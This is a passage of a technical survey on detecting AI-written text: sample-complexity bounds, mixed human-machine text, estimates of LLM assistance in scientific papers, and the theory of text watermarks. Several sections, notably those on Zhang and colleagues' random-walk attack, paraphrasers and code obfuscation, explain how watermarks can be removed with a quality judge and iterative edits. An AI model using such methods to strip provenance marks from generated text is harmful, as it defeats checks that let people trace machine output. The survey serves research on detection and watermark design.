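The number of samples a detector needs also depends on which source produces the distinguishing feature. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows this with a feature that one source never produces. If only machines produce it, in 10% of samples, a detector that flags any source showing it has no false positives and catches 90% of machines with 22 samples. If only people produce it, at the same rate, the detector has to infer a machine from the feature's absence, and it needs 44 samples to keep false positives below 1% and 88 to keep them below 0.01%.

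### Transformations multiply the price

On this view, a transformation increases the number of samples needed for detection, and prevents detection only if it reduces δ to zero. Halving δ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of samples the vote needs from about 600 to about 2,400. In the toy case, a rewriter that processes everyone's text reduces TV from 0.5 to 0.3, and the detector needs about 30 texts to do as well as it did with ten. Cropping also reduces n, so a crop that keeps a quarter of the sentences leaves a quarter of the samples, even if those samples are as informative as before.

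Detection can require too many samples to be practical. If each pass through a rewriter halves the distance δ, ten passes multiply the number of samples needed by about a million, so 600 samples become more than 600 million, which is more than any account has posted. The theorem and the random-walk argument of Ponde and colleagues are compatible, because a distance that shrinks geometrically without reaching zero satisfies both.

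In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, detection improved with length. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and the commercial tool ZeroGPT rose from about 50% to about 90% as passages from several models got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length. Two other results are weaker evidence. The estimated best AUROC rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences, but most six-word sequences occur only once in 500 passages, so even two collections of human text would look almost completely different by this measure. Giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 81%, so part of the gain probably came from how the researchers built the pairs or from a weak single-passage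 baseline.

### What counts as a sample

Posts by a bot may be nearly independent, but the sentences of an essay share a topic, a plan and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent text by dividing it into groups, such as the sentences on one topic. The groups are independent of one another. Within group j, which has cⱼ samples, each sample's expected value leans towards the average of the earlier ones with a strength ρⱼ between 0 and 1. Writing ℓ for ln(1/(1 − ε)) and S for the sum of (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ over the groups, the number of samples is of the order

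ℓ/δ² + S/δ + √(ℓS/δ³)

The added term S grows with the amount of text, and the proof only works if S/n is less than δ/2. For groups of ten and δ = 0.1, that means a ρ below about 0.056. At ρ = 0.02, the bound requires about 1,800 samples to guarantee a TV of 0.9, and above 0.056 it gives no guarantee at any length. Detection is still possible under stronger dependence, because a detector can take one sentence from each group and ignore the rest. Then 600 groups are enough, which means collecting 6,000 sentences.

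A teacher with a single essay cannot collect more groups, so the tokens have to serve as samples. If the tokens were independent, with a δ of 0.1 each, 600 of them, or roughly 450 words, would be enough. With a δ of 0.05, the vote would need 2,400 tokens, about 1,800 words, which is longer than many essays. Ghosal and colleagues note that how much text a single source offers depends on the application.

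Tests on single texts suggest that both length and the quality of the detector matter. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three detectors that need no training examples, on three collections of text and two generators. None caught 80% of machine texts at any length from 10 to 200 tokens. One of them, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%, according to a fitted formula. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified which company's model had written 971 of 973 English texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The two errors were on texts of 521 and 525 words, near the minimum length of 500. One text of that size can therefore be enough to identify its source, if the detector can use the whole range of differences between sources.

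### An unknown human distribution

The likelihood-ratio test requires the exact probabilities of human and machine writing, and the vote requires the frequency of the chosen feature in each. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, more realistically assume that neither distribution is known. They trained a classifier on texts from eight fields, including medicine, law and news, and took the human texts only from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to exclude machine writing. In a preliminary study, such classifiers did well in fields that dominated the training data and badly in fields that it covered thinly.

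More text does not correct a wrong estimate of how people or machines write, and it can make the resulting errors more frequent. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of machine sentences and a detector assumes it appears in 45% of human ones, so it flags any source above 50%. It will wrongly flag a person whose true rate is 52% about 84% of the time with 600 independent sentences, and about 97% of the time with 2,400. If the estimated human and machine distributions are δ apart in total variation distance, and each may be off by η, then a single distribution could fit both estimates whenever 2η is at least δ, and no amount of text could separate them. For example, an estimated gap of 0.1 is not enough if each estimate may be off by 0.05.

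Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic about detection partly because human writers are so diverse that a model can hardly match all of them at once. This diversity supports the claim that δ is above zero, but it also makes δ harder to use. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that human texts lie further from one another (0.47 on average) than machine texts do (0.30), and that classifiers fail when they treat human writing as one distribution. The two kinds of text were still 1.60 apart on the same scale, so a detector could model the compact machine class and treat human texts as exceptions to it. Such a detector would not need a single model of human writing, but it would still misclassify people whose writing falls within the machine class.

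### Text that people and machines write together

The theorem assumes that the same kind of author, human or machine, wrote every sample. If a person writes a share κ of the sentences in an otherwise machine-written text, in the ordinary human way, the gap per sentence falls from δ to (1 − κ)δ. The number of sentences needed for detection then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − κ)², which is about 1.6 for a 20% share and 4 for a 50% share.

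Carefully chosen changes can do much more. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, model a text in which each token comes from the language model with probability 1 − κ and from an arbitrary source, which can adapt to everything before it, with probability κ. Human writing can follow any of a whole class of styles. For each style, take the largest factor by which the model overuses any token in any context, and let R be the smallest of these factors. Li and colleagues prove that detection is impossible at every length if

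κ ≥ 1 − 1/R

Below that boundary, both error rates of a suitable test approach zero as the text gets longer. Once κ reaches the boundary, the model's remaining contribution never exceeds the human probability of any token, so the other source can make up the exact difference and reproduce a human style. The boundary is 20% for R = 1.25 and 50% for R = 2.

Because R depends on the most extreme context, a single phrase that the model uses twenty times as often as any human style would put the boundary at 95%. If that context is rare, a detector might need a very long text to benefit from it. Li and colleagues do not determine how long, and their test requires knowing both the human styles and κ. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for some pairs of distributions, a test that slightly underestimates the level of contamination ends up no better than guessing as samples accumulate.

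Practical detectors lose accuracy long before any such boundary is certain. Li and colleagues replaced about 20% of each machine-generated text, roughly 220 tokens long, with human passages. They tested Binoculars, a detector that compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to that model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 92% of the unaltered texts but only 59% of the mixed ones. A few very unusual human words can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the text, so Li and colleagues limited how far any single token could count towards human authorship. This raised the detection rate on the mixed texts to 86%, which shows that most of the lost evidence was still in the text.

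### Estimates for whole collections

The argument works best for large collections, because there are hundreds of thousands of samples and nobody has to accuse an individual author. With 100,000 independent papers, the vote needs a gap of less than 0.8 percentage points in how often a word appears to reach a total variation distance of 0.9.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They used 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", whose use had jumped after language models became widely available. For any set of these words, let q be the share of papers that contain at least one of them and p the share expected from people alone, extrapolated from the trend in 2018–2022. If β is the share of papers with machine assistance, and r is the unknown share of assisted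 papers that contain a word from the set, then

q = (1 − β)p + βr

Since r cannot exceed 1, β is at least (q − p)/(1 − p). The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, which implies that at least 25% of abstracts had machine assistance. Larger sets of words bring r closer to 1 and tighten the bound. Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest bound that is not too noisy as their estimate.

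An estimated 89% of papers from December 2025, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 68% of abstracts had machine assistance that left a trace in the vocabulary. For full papers, the estimate was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% for the whole of 2025. These figures count any such assistance, including translation and copy-editing, anywhere in papers with a median length of about 5,000 words, so they do not measure how much of the text machines wrote.

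Another method estimates α, the share of machine-modified text in a collection. As *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) describes it, the method models the collection as a mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P comes from word frequencies in human text and Q from those in machine paraphrases of the same text. It then picks the α that makes the observed sentences most likely. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies this method to computer-science papers posted to arXiv from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for others. The commercial detector Pangram gave 20.0% and 11.4%. The mixture method is sensitive to the choice of Q. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that used different prompts and models and estimated 35% and 18% for computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

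Their own method avoids Q but relies on the extrapolated p, and analysing more papers cannot correct an error in p. Of the 2025 papers, 95% contained at least one word from a fixed set. An expected share of 84% implies assistance in about 69% of papers, while 88% would imply 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points, but the simulated human vocabulary did not change over time, so the test did not check the extrapolation. Real authors may be picking up words from language models or avoiding them. Surveys provide an independent check, and in one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

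## The view that a determined rewriter can remove any watermark

A provider can plant a watermark that a detector finds within a few hundred words, so the detector doesn't have to search many samples for small natural differences. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a single procedure can remove any watermark from text or images without lowering the quality, even if the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

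*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) proved that one universal function can erase every reliable watermark that barely degrades the text. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the proof gives the eraser unlimited computing time and samples from the unmarked model. Anyone with that access could get unmarked text directly from the model. The attacker in the newer theorem can only send prompts to the watermarked model and run weaker models.

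### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues make assumptions that favor the defender. The watermarking scheme may use the model's inner workings, and the detector sees the secret key and the prompt, which is often unavailable in practice. A proof that watermarking fails under these assumptions therefore also applies when the defender has fewer advantages.

A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting, or edits to a limited share of the words. A strong watermark has to survive any attack that someone with limited computing power can carry out without significantly lowering the quality of the content. For example, a provider could add the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model" to its output, and a detector looking for that sentence would make few mistakes on unedited text. But this watermark would not be strong, because anyone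 can delete the sentence.

The definition of a strong watermark depends on what counts as quality. Zhang and colleagues use a function Q(x, y) that scores from 0 to 1 how well y answers the prompt x, whoever wrote it. Two essays on the same topic have the same quality if they would get the same grade, even if they argue for different things. An attacker who receives a marked answer y and returns y′ breaks the scheme with probability s if, for every model and prompt that the scheme covers,

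P(the detector does not flag y′, and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)) ≥ s

An attacker without the key cannot expect s to exceed 1 − f, where f, the false-positive rate, is the largest chance that the detector flags any fixed answer when the key is random. This definition needs no assumption about how people write, unlike the false-positive rate of a detector that works without a watermark.

### What the attacker must be able to do

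The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing one. The attacker could use a small open model as the judge, or ask the watermarked model itself. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a shorter account of the work, adds that the watermark cannot interfere with these judgments, because a yes-or-no verdict or a single number allows too little variation to carry one.

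The other assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes, such as replacing a few words in a text or redrawing a patch of an image, and that each change has at least some fixed chance r of leaving the quality as high as before. Most changes may lower the quality, since the attacker can discard those. A series of accepted changes must also be able to turn any good answer into any other.

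The last condition concerns a graph like the one Ponde and colleagues use for paraphrasing, except that the points are the answers with quality of at least q and the lines are single changes. Zhang and colleagues require this graph to be irreducible, meaning that a path exists between any two points, and aperiodic, meaning that a random walk on it is not limited to returning to a point at fixed intervals. These conditions ensure that the walk settles into the same stationary distribution wherever it starts.

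The walk of Ponde and colleagues has to end up close to human writing, whereas a walk that removes a watermark only has to end at text that does not depend on the key. A detector that does not rely on a watermark might still recognise that text as machine-made.

### Why the walk ends without the mark

The attacker measures the quality q₀ of the marked answer, then repeatedly proposes a random change to the current answer and keeps the change only if the result scores at least q₀. The final answer therefore also scores at least q₀.

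After enough accepted changes, the distribution of the current answer is within a small distance d of the stationary distribution. The number of changes this takes is the mixing time, which is long if the spectral gap is small. The stationary distribution depends on the possible changes and the judge of quality, both of which are fixed before the provider draws the key. So the final answer is like one chosen by someone who has never seen the watermarked text, and the detector flags it with probability about f.

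A low false-positive rate therefore works against the defender. If f is 1%, then on average over the keys the detector marks at most 1% of the good answers, weighted by how often the walk visits them. At most one key in ten can mark 10% or more. The marked answers are a small part of the graph, so a walk whose position no longer depends on its start will probably end outside them.

A watermark can become undetectable well before the walk nears its stationary distribution. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, each accepted change redraws one random token, no token affects the others, and the green list is the same at every position. About 1,660 changes then bring the walk within 0.05 of its stationary distribution, by the bound for independent choices in the analysis of Ponde and colleagues. The expected z-score shrinks by 0.5% with each change, so it falls from 6.2 to 1.6 after about 270 changes,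 when about a quarter of the original tokens are still in place. An attacker who cannot run the detector does not know when the watermark has become undetectable, and Zhang and colleagues give no estimate of the mixing time for real text.

One step of the proof needs an extra condition. The walk's stationary distribution depends on the starting quality q₀, so the theorem holds in general only if the quality of the marked answer is independent of the key. Suppose there are 100 grades of quality, with answers a hundred times rarer at each higher grade. The key selects a grade, the model always answers at that grade, and the detector flags every answer of exactly that grade. Any fixed answer then has a 1% chance of being flagged. But a walk that accepts everything at or above the starting grade will usually finish at the starting grade and be flagged, because about 99% of the allowed answers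 are there. An attacker who insisted on a slightly higher grade would escape detection, and ordinary schemes try not to affect quality at all.

### Why the guarantee is 45%

In the main version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − f)/2. The factor of one half comes from the graph condition. Zhang and colleagues require the good answers to form a connected graph at every quality level from q_min to 1, where q_min is the median quality of the model's marked answers, or the lowest median if it differs between models or prompts. A marked answer reaches the median at least half the time, and in those cases the walk works. If the answer falls below the median, the walk might still succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

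Zhang and colleagues use the median rather than the quality of the particular answer because the median is an average property of all keys and does not depend on the one in use. In one corollary, the scheme has a false-positive rate of 10% and half of the proposed changes preserve quality. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of about 0.9/2, or 45%, and the number of proposed changes is proportional to the mixing time. If the mixing time were 1,000 accepted changes, about 2,110 proposals would be enough to reach it with 99% probability.

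The extended theorem replaces the median with any percentile v:

s = (1 − v/100) · (1 − f) · (1 − d) · P(the attacker accepts enough changes)

If v = 10, f = 1% and the last two factors are close to 1, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time. The drawback of a lower v is that the graph must be connected over a wider range of quality levels. For any v, that range includes the very best answers, which may be few and far apart.

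### The 2023 demonstration

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023. The model continued news articles from their first 20 tokens, usually for 200 tokens, with one of three watermarks. These were the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues; Unigram, a variant of that scheme designed to withstand a limited number of edits; and EXP, which is distortion-free. A much weaker language model proposed replacements for short stretches of text. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, rejected replacements that lowered the quality, and GPT-3.5 checked the rest for basic errors.

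| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | Average p-value after | Quality change, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

In the last column, −1 would mean that GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original, and +1 that it always strongly preferred the rewritten text. In one example from the green-list tests, the z-score fell from 7.3 to 5.4 after five accepted changes, 4.6 after ten and 2.8 after fifteen. As texts got longer, the z-score of the watermarked output kept rising, but that of the rewritten output levelled off.

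These figures show that the watermarks could be removed, but they do not confirm the theorem's claim that the random walk ends at a text that does not depend on the starting text. The researchers scored the text along the way and stopped once z fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, so most of the final scores were bound to be just under it. If the final text did not depend on the starting text, the average z would be about 0 and the average p-value about 0.5. An attacker normally lacks the secret key needed to compute the score. For that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping only after most of the words have changed.

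The quality scores also make the attack look better than it was, because they average only the texts from which it had removed the watermark and count a slight preference for either version as zero. The weaker model could not have written the articles by itself. When Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 complete continuations, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. Most of the quality therefore came from the starting text and the quality filter.

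Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on two image watermarks in a smaller experiment. They call these results preliminary because the model that redrew patches was not much weaker than the one that made the images. They chose generality over efficiency throughout, and regard the experiments as a proof of concept. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) later tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice.

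### Keeping the quality without keeping the meaning

Critics objected that the attack does not preserve the content of the answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that attackers often do not need it to. Someone who asks for a fake news story about an event wants it to be convincing, and does not care whether the quotations and minor details match the first draft.

They also concede that the theorem would fail without this freedom. If a prompt asks for a story, the model can choose the characters' names and appearance, and a watermark can use those choices. Removing the mark may then be impossible without changing the characters. If the prompt specifies the names, neither the watermark nor the attacker can change them.

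The proof that watermarks can be removed assumes that the prompt determines the set of acceptable answers before anyone draws a key. If the attacker must preserve the meaning of a particular marked answer, the acceptable answers are the paraphrases of that text, and the key influenced which text was generated. The detector may then flag nearly all of them, even if it flags only 1% of good answers to the prompt. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that someone who has picked one draft out of several, or who needs to keep a particular argument, can remove the mark.

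### Answers with no room to vary

Another objection is that some prompts don't allow small changes to the answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system of linear equations with one solution and a prescribed format. Any change would make the answer wrong, so the attack's random walk cannot start. They reply that such an answer cannot carry a watermark either, because watermarking requires the model to have more than one acceptable answer to choose from.

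Suppose a prompt has N acceptable answers and the marked model always gives one of them. If the detector's false-positive rate is f, then for a random key it flags at most N·f of these answers on average. The chance that it flags any of them is no higher, so its true-positive rate is at most N·f. With ten acceptable answers and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 10% of the marked answers. To catch nearly all of them, it needs a prompt with about 100 or more acceptable answers.

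Deployed watermarks have the same limit. Anthropic explains that its watermark cannot affect the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", because only "Mathematica" is correct. Code generally carries less of the watermark than prose because it often has to be exact.

A watermark designed to survive rewording needs a model's possible outputs to vary in meaning. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) points out that a model may produce many different outputs that all mean the same thing, which leaves such a watermark no variation to use. The paper calls this variation in meaning semantic entropy and finds that detection power grows with it.

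The reply of Zhang and colleagues still leaves a gap. A watermark needs many good answers, while the attack also needs small changes that connect them. For example, there are more than 10²¹ completed sudoku grids, so a model asked for one has ample room for a watermark, but changing any single cell breaks the grid. Swapping two digits throughout, such as every 3 with every 7, gives another valid grid. However, such swaps reach only 362,880 versions of each grid, and a watermark in the underlying pattern would survive them all. Zhang and colleagues allow for changes more abstract than replacing one piece at a time, so another set of moves might connect all the grids, but their theorem doesn't provide a way to find one. The assumption that small changes connect the good answers is much more plausible for essays and stories, where there are usually many ways to alter a sentence.

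Good answers that the model would almost never give might lie in isolated parts of the graph, so Zhang and colleagues also propose weighting each answer by its probability under the model. Such answers then hardly count.

For code, the assumption that an attacker can judge quality can be the harder one to satisfy. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a perfect judge would have to determine whether any given program behaves as the prompt requires, which is impossible in general for the same reason that no program can decide whether every other program will halt. An attacker needs only a judge that is good enough for one task, but the paper argues that even this takes a great deal of computation. Some changes, such as renaming a variable throughout a program, need no judge because they don't affect the program's behaviour. *Disappearing Ink* also shows that obfuscation, which rewrites code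 while preserving what it does, breaks one family of code watermarks.

### The hash-function thought experiment

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker more than the defender, and they illustrate this with a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, here one between 1 and 2²⁵⁶. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds the condition that the answer's hash be below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one remains. If exactly one remains, a model that follows the prompt must give that answer and so cannot embed a watermark.

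For large N, exactly one answer remains about 37% of the time, none remain about 37% of the time, and two or more remain about 26% of the time. The attacker can try again by adding a random string to the hash's input, which selects a different set of answers, and can find a suitable N by repeated halving.

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues noted that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions, but that is no longer true. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, a standard hash function, in a sequence of 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in order and carry four 32-bit numbers from each round to the next. With one provider's service, 34 runs produced a result, and 21 of those were exactly right. Another 71 runs looped, stopped early or ended without a result. The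 model also got the right hash when a second copy of it replaced the tools. A model that can run code can compute a hash in an instant.

The model has to find the answer that passes as well as compute the hash. Without some structure in the hash function to exploit, it would have to try about N answers, and a text of 200 tokens with one nat of free choice per token has about 10⁸⁷ possibilities. A model could meet a condition that one answer in 1,000 satisfies, but this uses only 6.9 of the 200 nats and leaves plenty for a watermark. If the model writes 1,000 drafts with its watermark switched on and picks the one that passes, that draft is still watermarked. The experiment therefore remains an intuition about very capable models, as Zhang and colleagues intended.

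The argument about judges has held up better, since it depends only on models getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. Better models can also make the attack unnecessary, because anyone who can run an unmarked model that answers a prompt just as well as the marked one can use that instead.

### A no-go theorem for paraphrasers

In *Fragile by Design* (2025), Falahati and Golab model watermarking as a game between the provider and a paraphraser who must preserve the text's meaning. They prove that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible, and find that robustness is still fragile against less than ideal paraphrasers. Their ε–δ framework describes the trade-off between robustness (ε) and distortion of meaning (δ). They conclude that removing a watermark is often easier than embedding one that lasts.

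The main idealisation is the perfect paraphraser, which extracts a text's meaning and writes it out afresh, with no trace of the original wording. Any mark in the wording disappears, because the new wording does not depend on the key. Real paraphrasers tend to reuse phrases and sentence structure, and each reused phrase can carry part of the mark.

Whether a watermark in a text's meaning can be detected after paraphrasing depends on how "imperceptible" is defined. If the output under each key must stay within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the unmarked model's output, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of marked texts, even before any paraphrasing. If only the average over all keys has to match the unmarked model, as in a distortion-free scheme, each key can favour different meanings, so the mark can survive a paraphrase that preserves the meaning.

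Other impossibility results also depend on strict definitions. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, proves that no scheme can combine reliable detection, few false positives, undetectability without the key and perfect robustness. Perfect robustness means that no efficient attacker can find any image of the same quality on which the detector gives a different result. An unrelated image of equal quality would count as a successful attack, so the definition requires more than the survival of a mark in one picture. *Catch-22* (2026) derives a similar conflict between robustness, stealth and reliable verification from how fast editing depletes the statistical evidence.

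Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover weak watermarks, which they expect to remain useful for keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation harder for people who will not put much effort into hiding it. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) uses coding theory to study how much corruption such a watermark can tolerate.

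## The view that a watermark survives up to a fixed amount of change

Several cryptographers have settled for weak watermarks, which only have to survive a stated set of changes. They limit how much of a text an editor may change, then prove that the detector still finds the mark in any text edited within that limit. The problem resembles sending a message over a noisy telephone or radio link, with the watermark as the message and the editing as the noise. Engineers solved that problem long ago with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some of its symbols have changed.

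### A code that looks like coin tosses

An ordinary error-correcting code would make a poor watermark, because anyone who collected enough output could spot its regular structure. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) proposed a code that produces strings of bits called codewords. Without a secret key, no efficient program can tell a collection of these codewords from random bits. A decoder that has the key can recognise a codeword even after a limited share of its bits has changed.

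To turn the code into a watermark, the provider feeds codewords to the model in place of its random numbers. Christ and Gunn explain this for a model that writes in bits. Suppose the model would normally write a 1 with probability p, where p is at most ½. If the next codeword bit is 1, the model writes a 1 with probability 2p, and if it is 0, the model writes a 0. (For p above ½, 0 and 1 swap roles.) Half of all codeword bits are 1, so the overall probability of writing a 1 is still p. But the written bit agrees with the codeword bit with probability ½ + p, which is 100% at p = 0.5, 80% at p = 0.3 and 51% at p = 0.01. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of a codeword and runs the decoder on it.

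The model's predictability therefore introduces errors into the codeword before anyone edits the text. If p is 0.3 throughout, 20% of the bits are already wrong. An editor who then flips a random 20% of the bits raises the error rate to 32%, which the code must tolerate.

Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark has three properties. Soundness means the detector almost never flags a text written independently of the key. Undetectability means no efficient program can tell the marked model from the original, however many responses it requests. This also protects quality, because an efficient program could use any loss of quality it could measure to tell the two models apart. Robustness means the detector almost always flags marked text after the permitted edits, provided the text is long enough and has enough entropy.

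Undetectability is a stronger requirement than being distortion-free. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give an extreme example. A provider draws one random string of bits as its key and returns that string whenever a user asks for random bits. Each response on its own has exactly the right distribution, but a second request reveals the watermark because it returns the same string.

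### How the key finds a damaged codeword

The key in Christ and Gunn's code is a list of parity checks. Each check names t positions, and apart from some noise that the encoder adds on purpose, the bits at those positions always add up to an even number. A random string passes each check half the time. A codeword in which a share e of the bits is wrong passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t

The decoder counts how many checks the text passes. At an error rate of 20%, checks on three positions succeed 60.8% of the time, and about 340 such checks put the count four standard deviations above chance. Checks on ten positions succeed only 50.3% of the time, so reaching four standard deviations takes about 440,000 checks.

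Short checks survive more noise but are easier for an outsider to find by trial and error. A code with 16,384 positions has about 730 billion sets of three positions and more than 10³⁵ sets of ten. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that one image watermark uses checks on three positions, so a motivated attacker could recover its key. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow slowly with the length of the codeword. Their proof of undetectability then assumes that Learning Parity with Noise, a well-studied problem, is hard to solve. But searching for the checks still takes far less time than cryptographers would like, and every pseudorandom code before late 2025 had the same weakness.

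A watermark with all three guarantees requires a pseudorandom code. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains this using a model that outputs random bits. If a provider can watermark that model undetectably and robustly, the watermarked outputs are codewords of a pseudorandom code. By the same reasoning, a watermark that resists an attacker who can query the detector requires a code that resists an attacker who can query the decoder.

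### Insertions and deletions

Inserting or deleting one word shifts all the words after it, so a detector that compares text and key position by position fails to match the words after the edit. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by searching for the best alignment. The key is a long sequence of random numbers that the provider and the detector share. For each response, the model starts at a random point in the sequence and uses the numbers from there to choose its tokens. The detector searches the sequence for a good match to the text, allowing skipped and extra tokens with a penalty. In tests on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough for a p-value of 0.01 after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens.

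The proven guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. Kuditipudi and colleagues define a text's watermark potential as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose. For one version of the scheme, at a potential of ½, their bound guarantees a p-value of 0.01 only for texts of at least about 17,000 tokens. Replacing 30% of the tokens roughly doubles the required length. Their bound for insertions and deletions is weaker still. Even at the highest possible potential, it gives no guarantee for blocks shorter than about 5,000 tokens, and for longer blocks it covers fewer than two edits per thousand tokens. They acknowledge that their analysis is not tight.

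The fixed sequence also limits variety, because with n starting points, responses to one prompt begin to repeat after about √n requests, and a longer sequence slows detection. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) let the model jump at random to one of several nearby positions after each number. The number of possible responses then grows exponentially with their length, and detection is faster. This scheme is practical but has no proof of undetectability. They also describe an undetectable scheme, but only as a theoretical construction, and they consider all earlier undetectable schemes for language models impractical.

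Christ and Gunn handle deletions by spreading each codeword bit over a long block. The encoder draws a random block whose majority value equals the bit. In a random block of 10,000 bits, one value typically outnumbers the other by about 100, so a few stray bits rarely change the majority. Random deletions shorten all the blocks by about the same proportion, so the decoder can cut what remains into equal parts and take the majority of each. The proof needs each block to have many more bits than there are blocks, so a codeword of 1,000 bits requires well over a million bits of text. It also assumes that the model's own errors are independent, which Golowich and Moitra reject because earlier words in real language strongly influence later ones.

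Golowich and Moitra use each token to represent a position in a codeword. For example, the codeword might have 1,000 bits, about half of them 1s. Each token then represents a number from 1 to 1,000, and the model favours tokens that represent the position of a 1. The detector collects the positions from the text and rebuilds the codeword from them. Inserting a token adds at most one wrong position and deleting a token removes at most one, while the other tokens still represent the same positions. The scheme therefore tolerates a constant share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them.

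### How much free choice each scheme needs

Naming positions requires entropy. Golowich and Moitra's scheme needs a vocabulary that grows with the level of security and an average entropy per token that is a constant fraction of the maximum. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 15.6 bits per token, so even a tenth of it is 1.6 bits. Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

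Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, designed a scheme for low-entropy text. The key assigns a random bit to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the provider draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their bits differ, it keeps the candidate whose bit matches the codeword. Otherwise it picks one at random. Codeword bits look random, so the choice does not change the model's word frequencies in any way an outsider could notice. When the next token is equally likely to be either of two, the chosen token's bit matches the codeword 62.5% of the time on average, against 50% by chance.

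Mazor and colleagues prove that this mark survives random substitutions of up to just under half of the tokens, if the passage is long enough and a constant share of its tokens have one bit of entropy. In their model, the editor can choose each word's replacement in advance, so the proof covers someone who swaps randomly chosen words for synonyms from a list. Christ and Gunn's proof concerns random changes to individual bits. Their random-error model does not describe word substitutions, which change several bits of a word's binary encoding together.

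The codes of Christ and colleagues go furthest in the edits they allow. They start from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, then shuffle its positions, scramble the symbols at each position and add noise. The shuffles and scramblings are the secret key. For text with entropy α per token, the mark survives worst-case edits to a share of the text on the order of α⁷, even if the editor holds the key. Halving the entropy divides that share by about 128. Undetectability depends on a new conjecture that the scrambled codewords look random. Christ and colleagues show that this conjecture fails in general if any of the three steps is omitted.

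| Scheme | Entropy it needs | Edits its proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Tokens that the model was not nearly certain to choose | Most tokens replaced, in a long text; very few insertions and deletions |
| Christ and Gunn | A constant share of the bits uncertain | Random changes to just under half the bits; random deletion of any share below 100% if the model's errors are independent |
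| Golowich and Moitra | A constant share of the maximum, with a large vocabulary | A constant share of arbitrary edits |
| Mazor and colleagues | One bit in a constant share of tokens | Random replacement of just under half the tokens |
| Christ and colleagues | α per token | A share of about α⁷, chosen by someone with the key |

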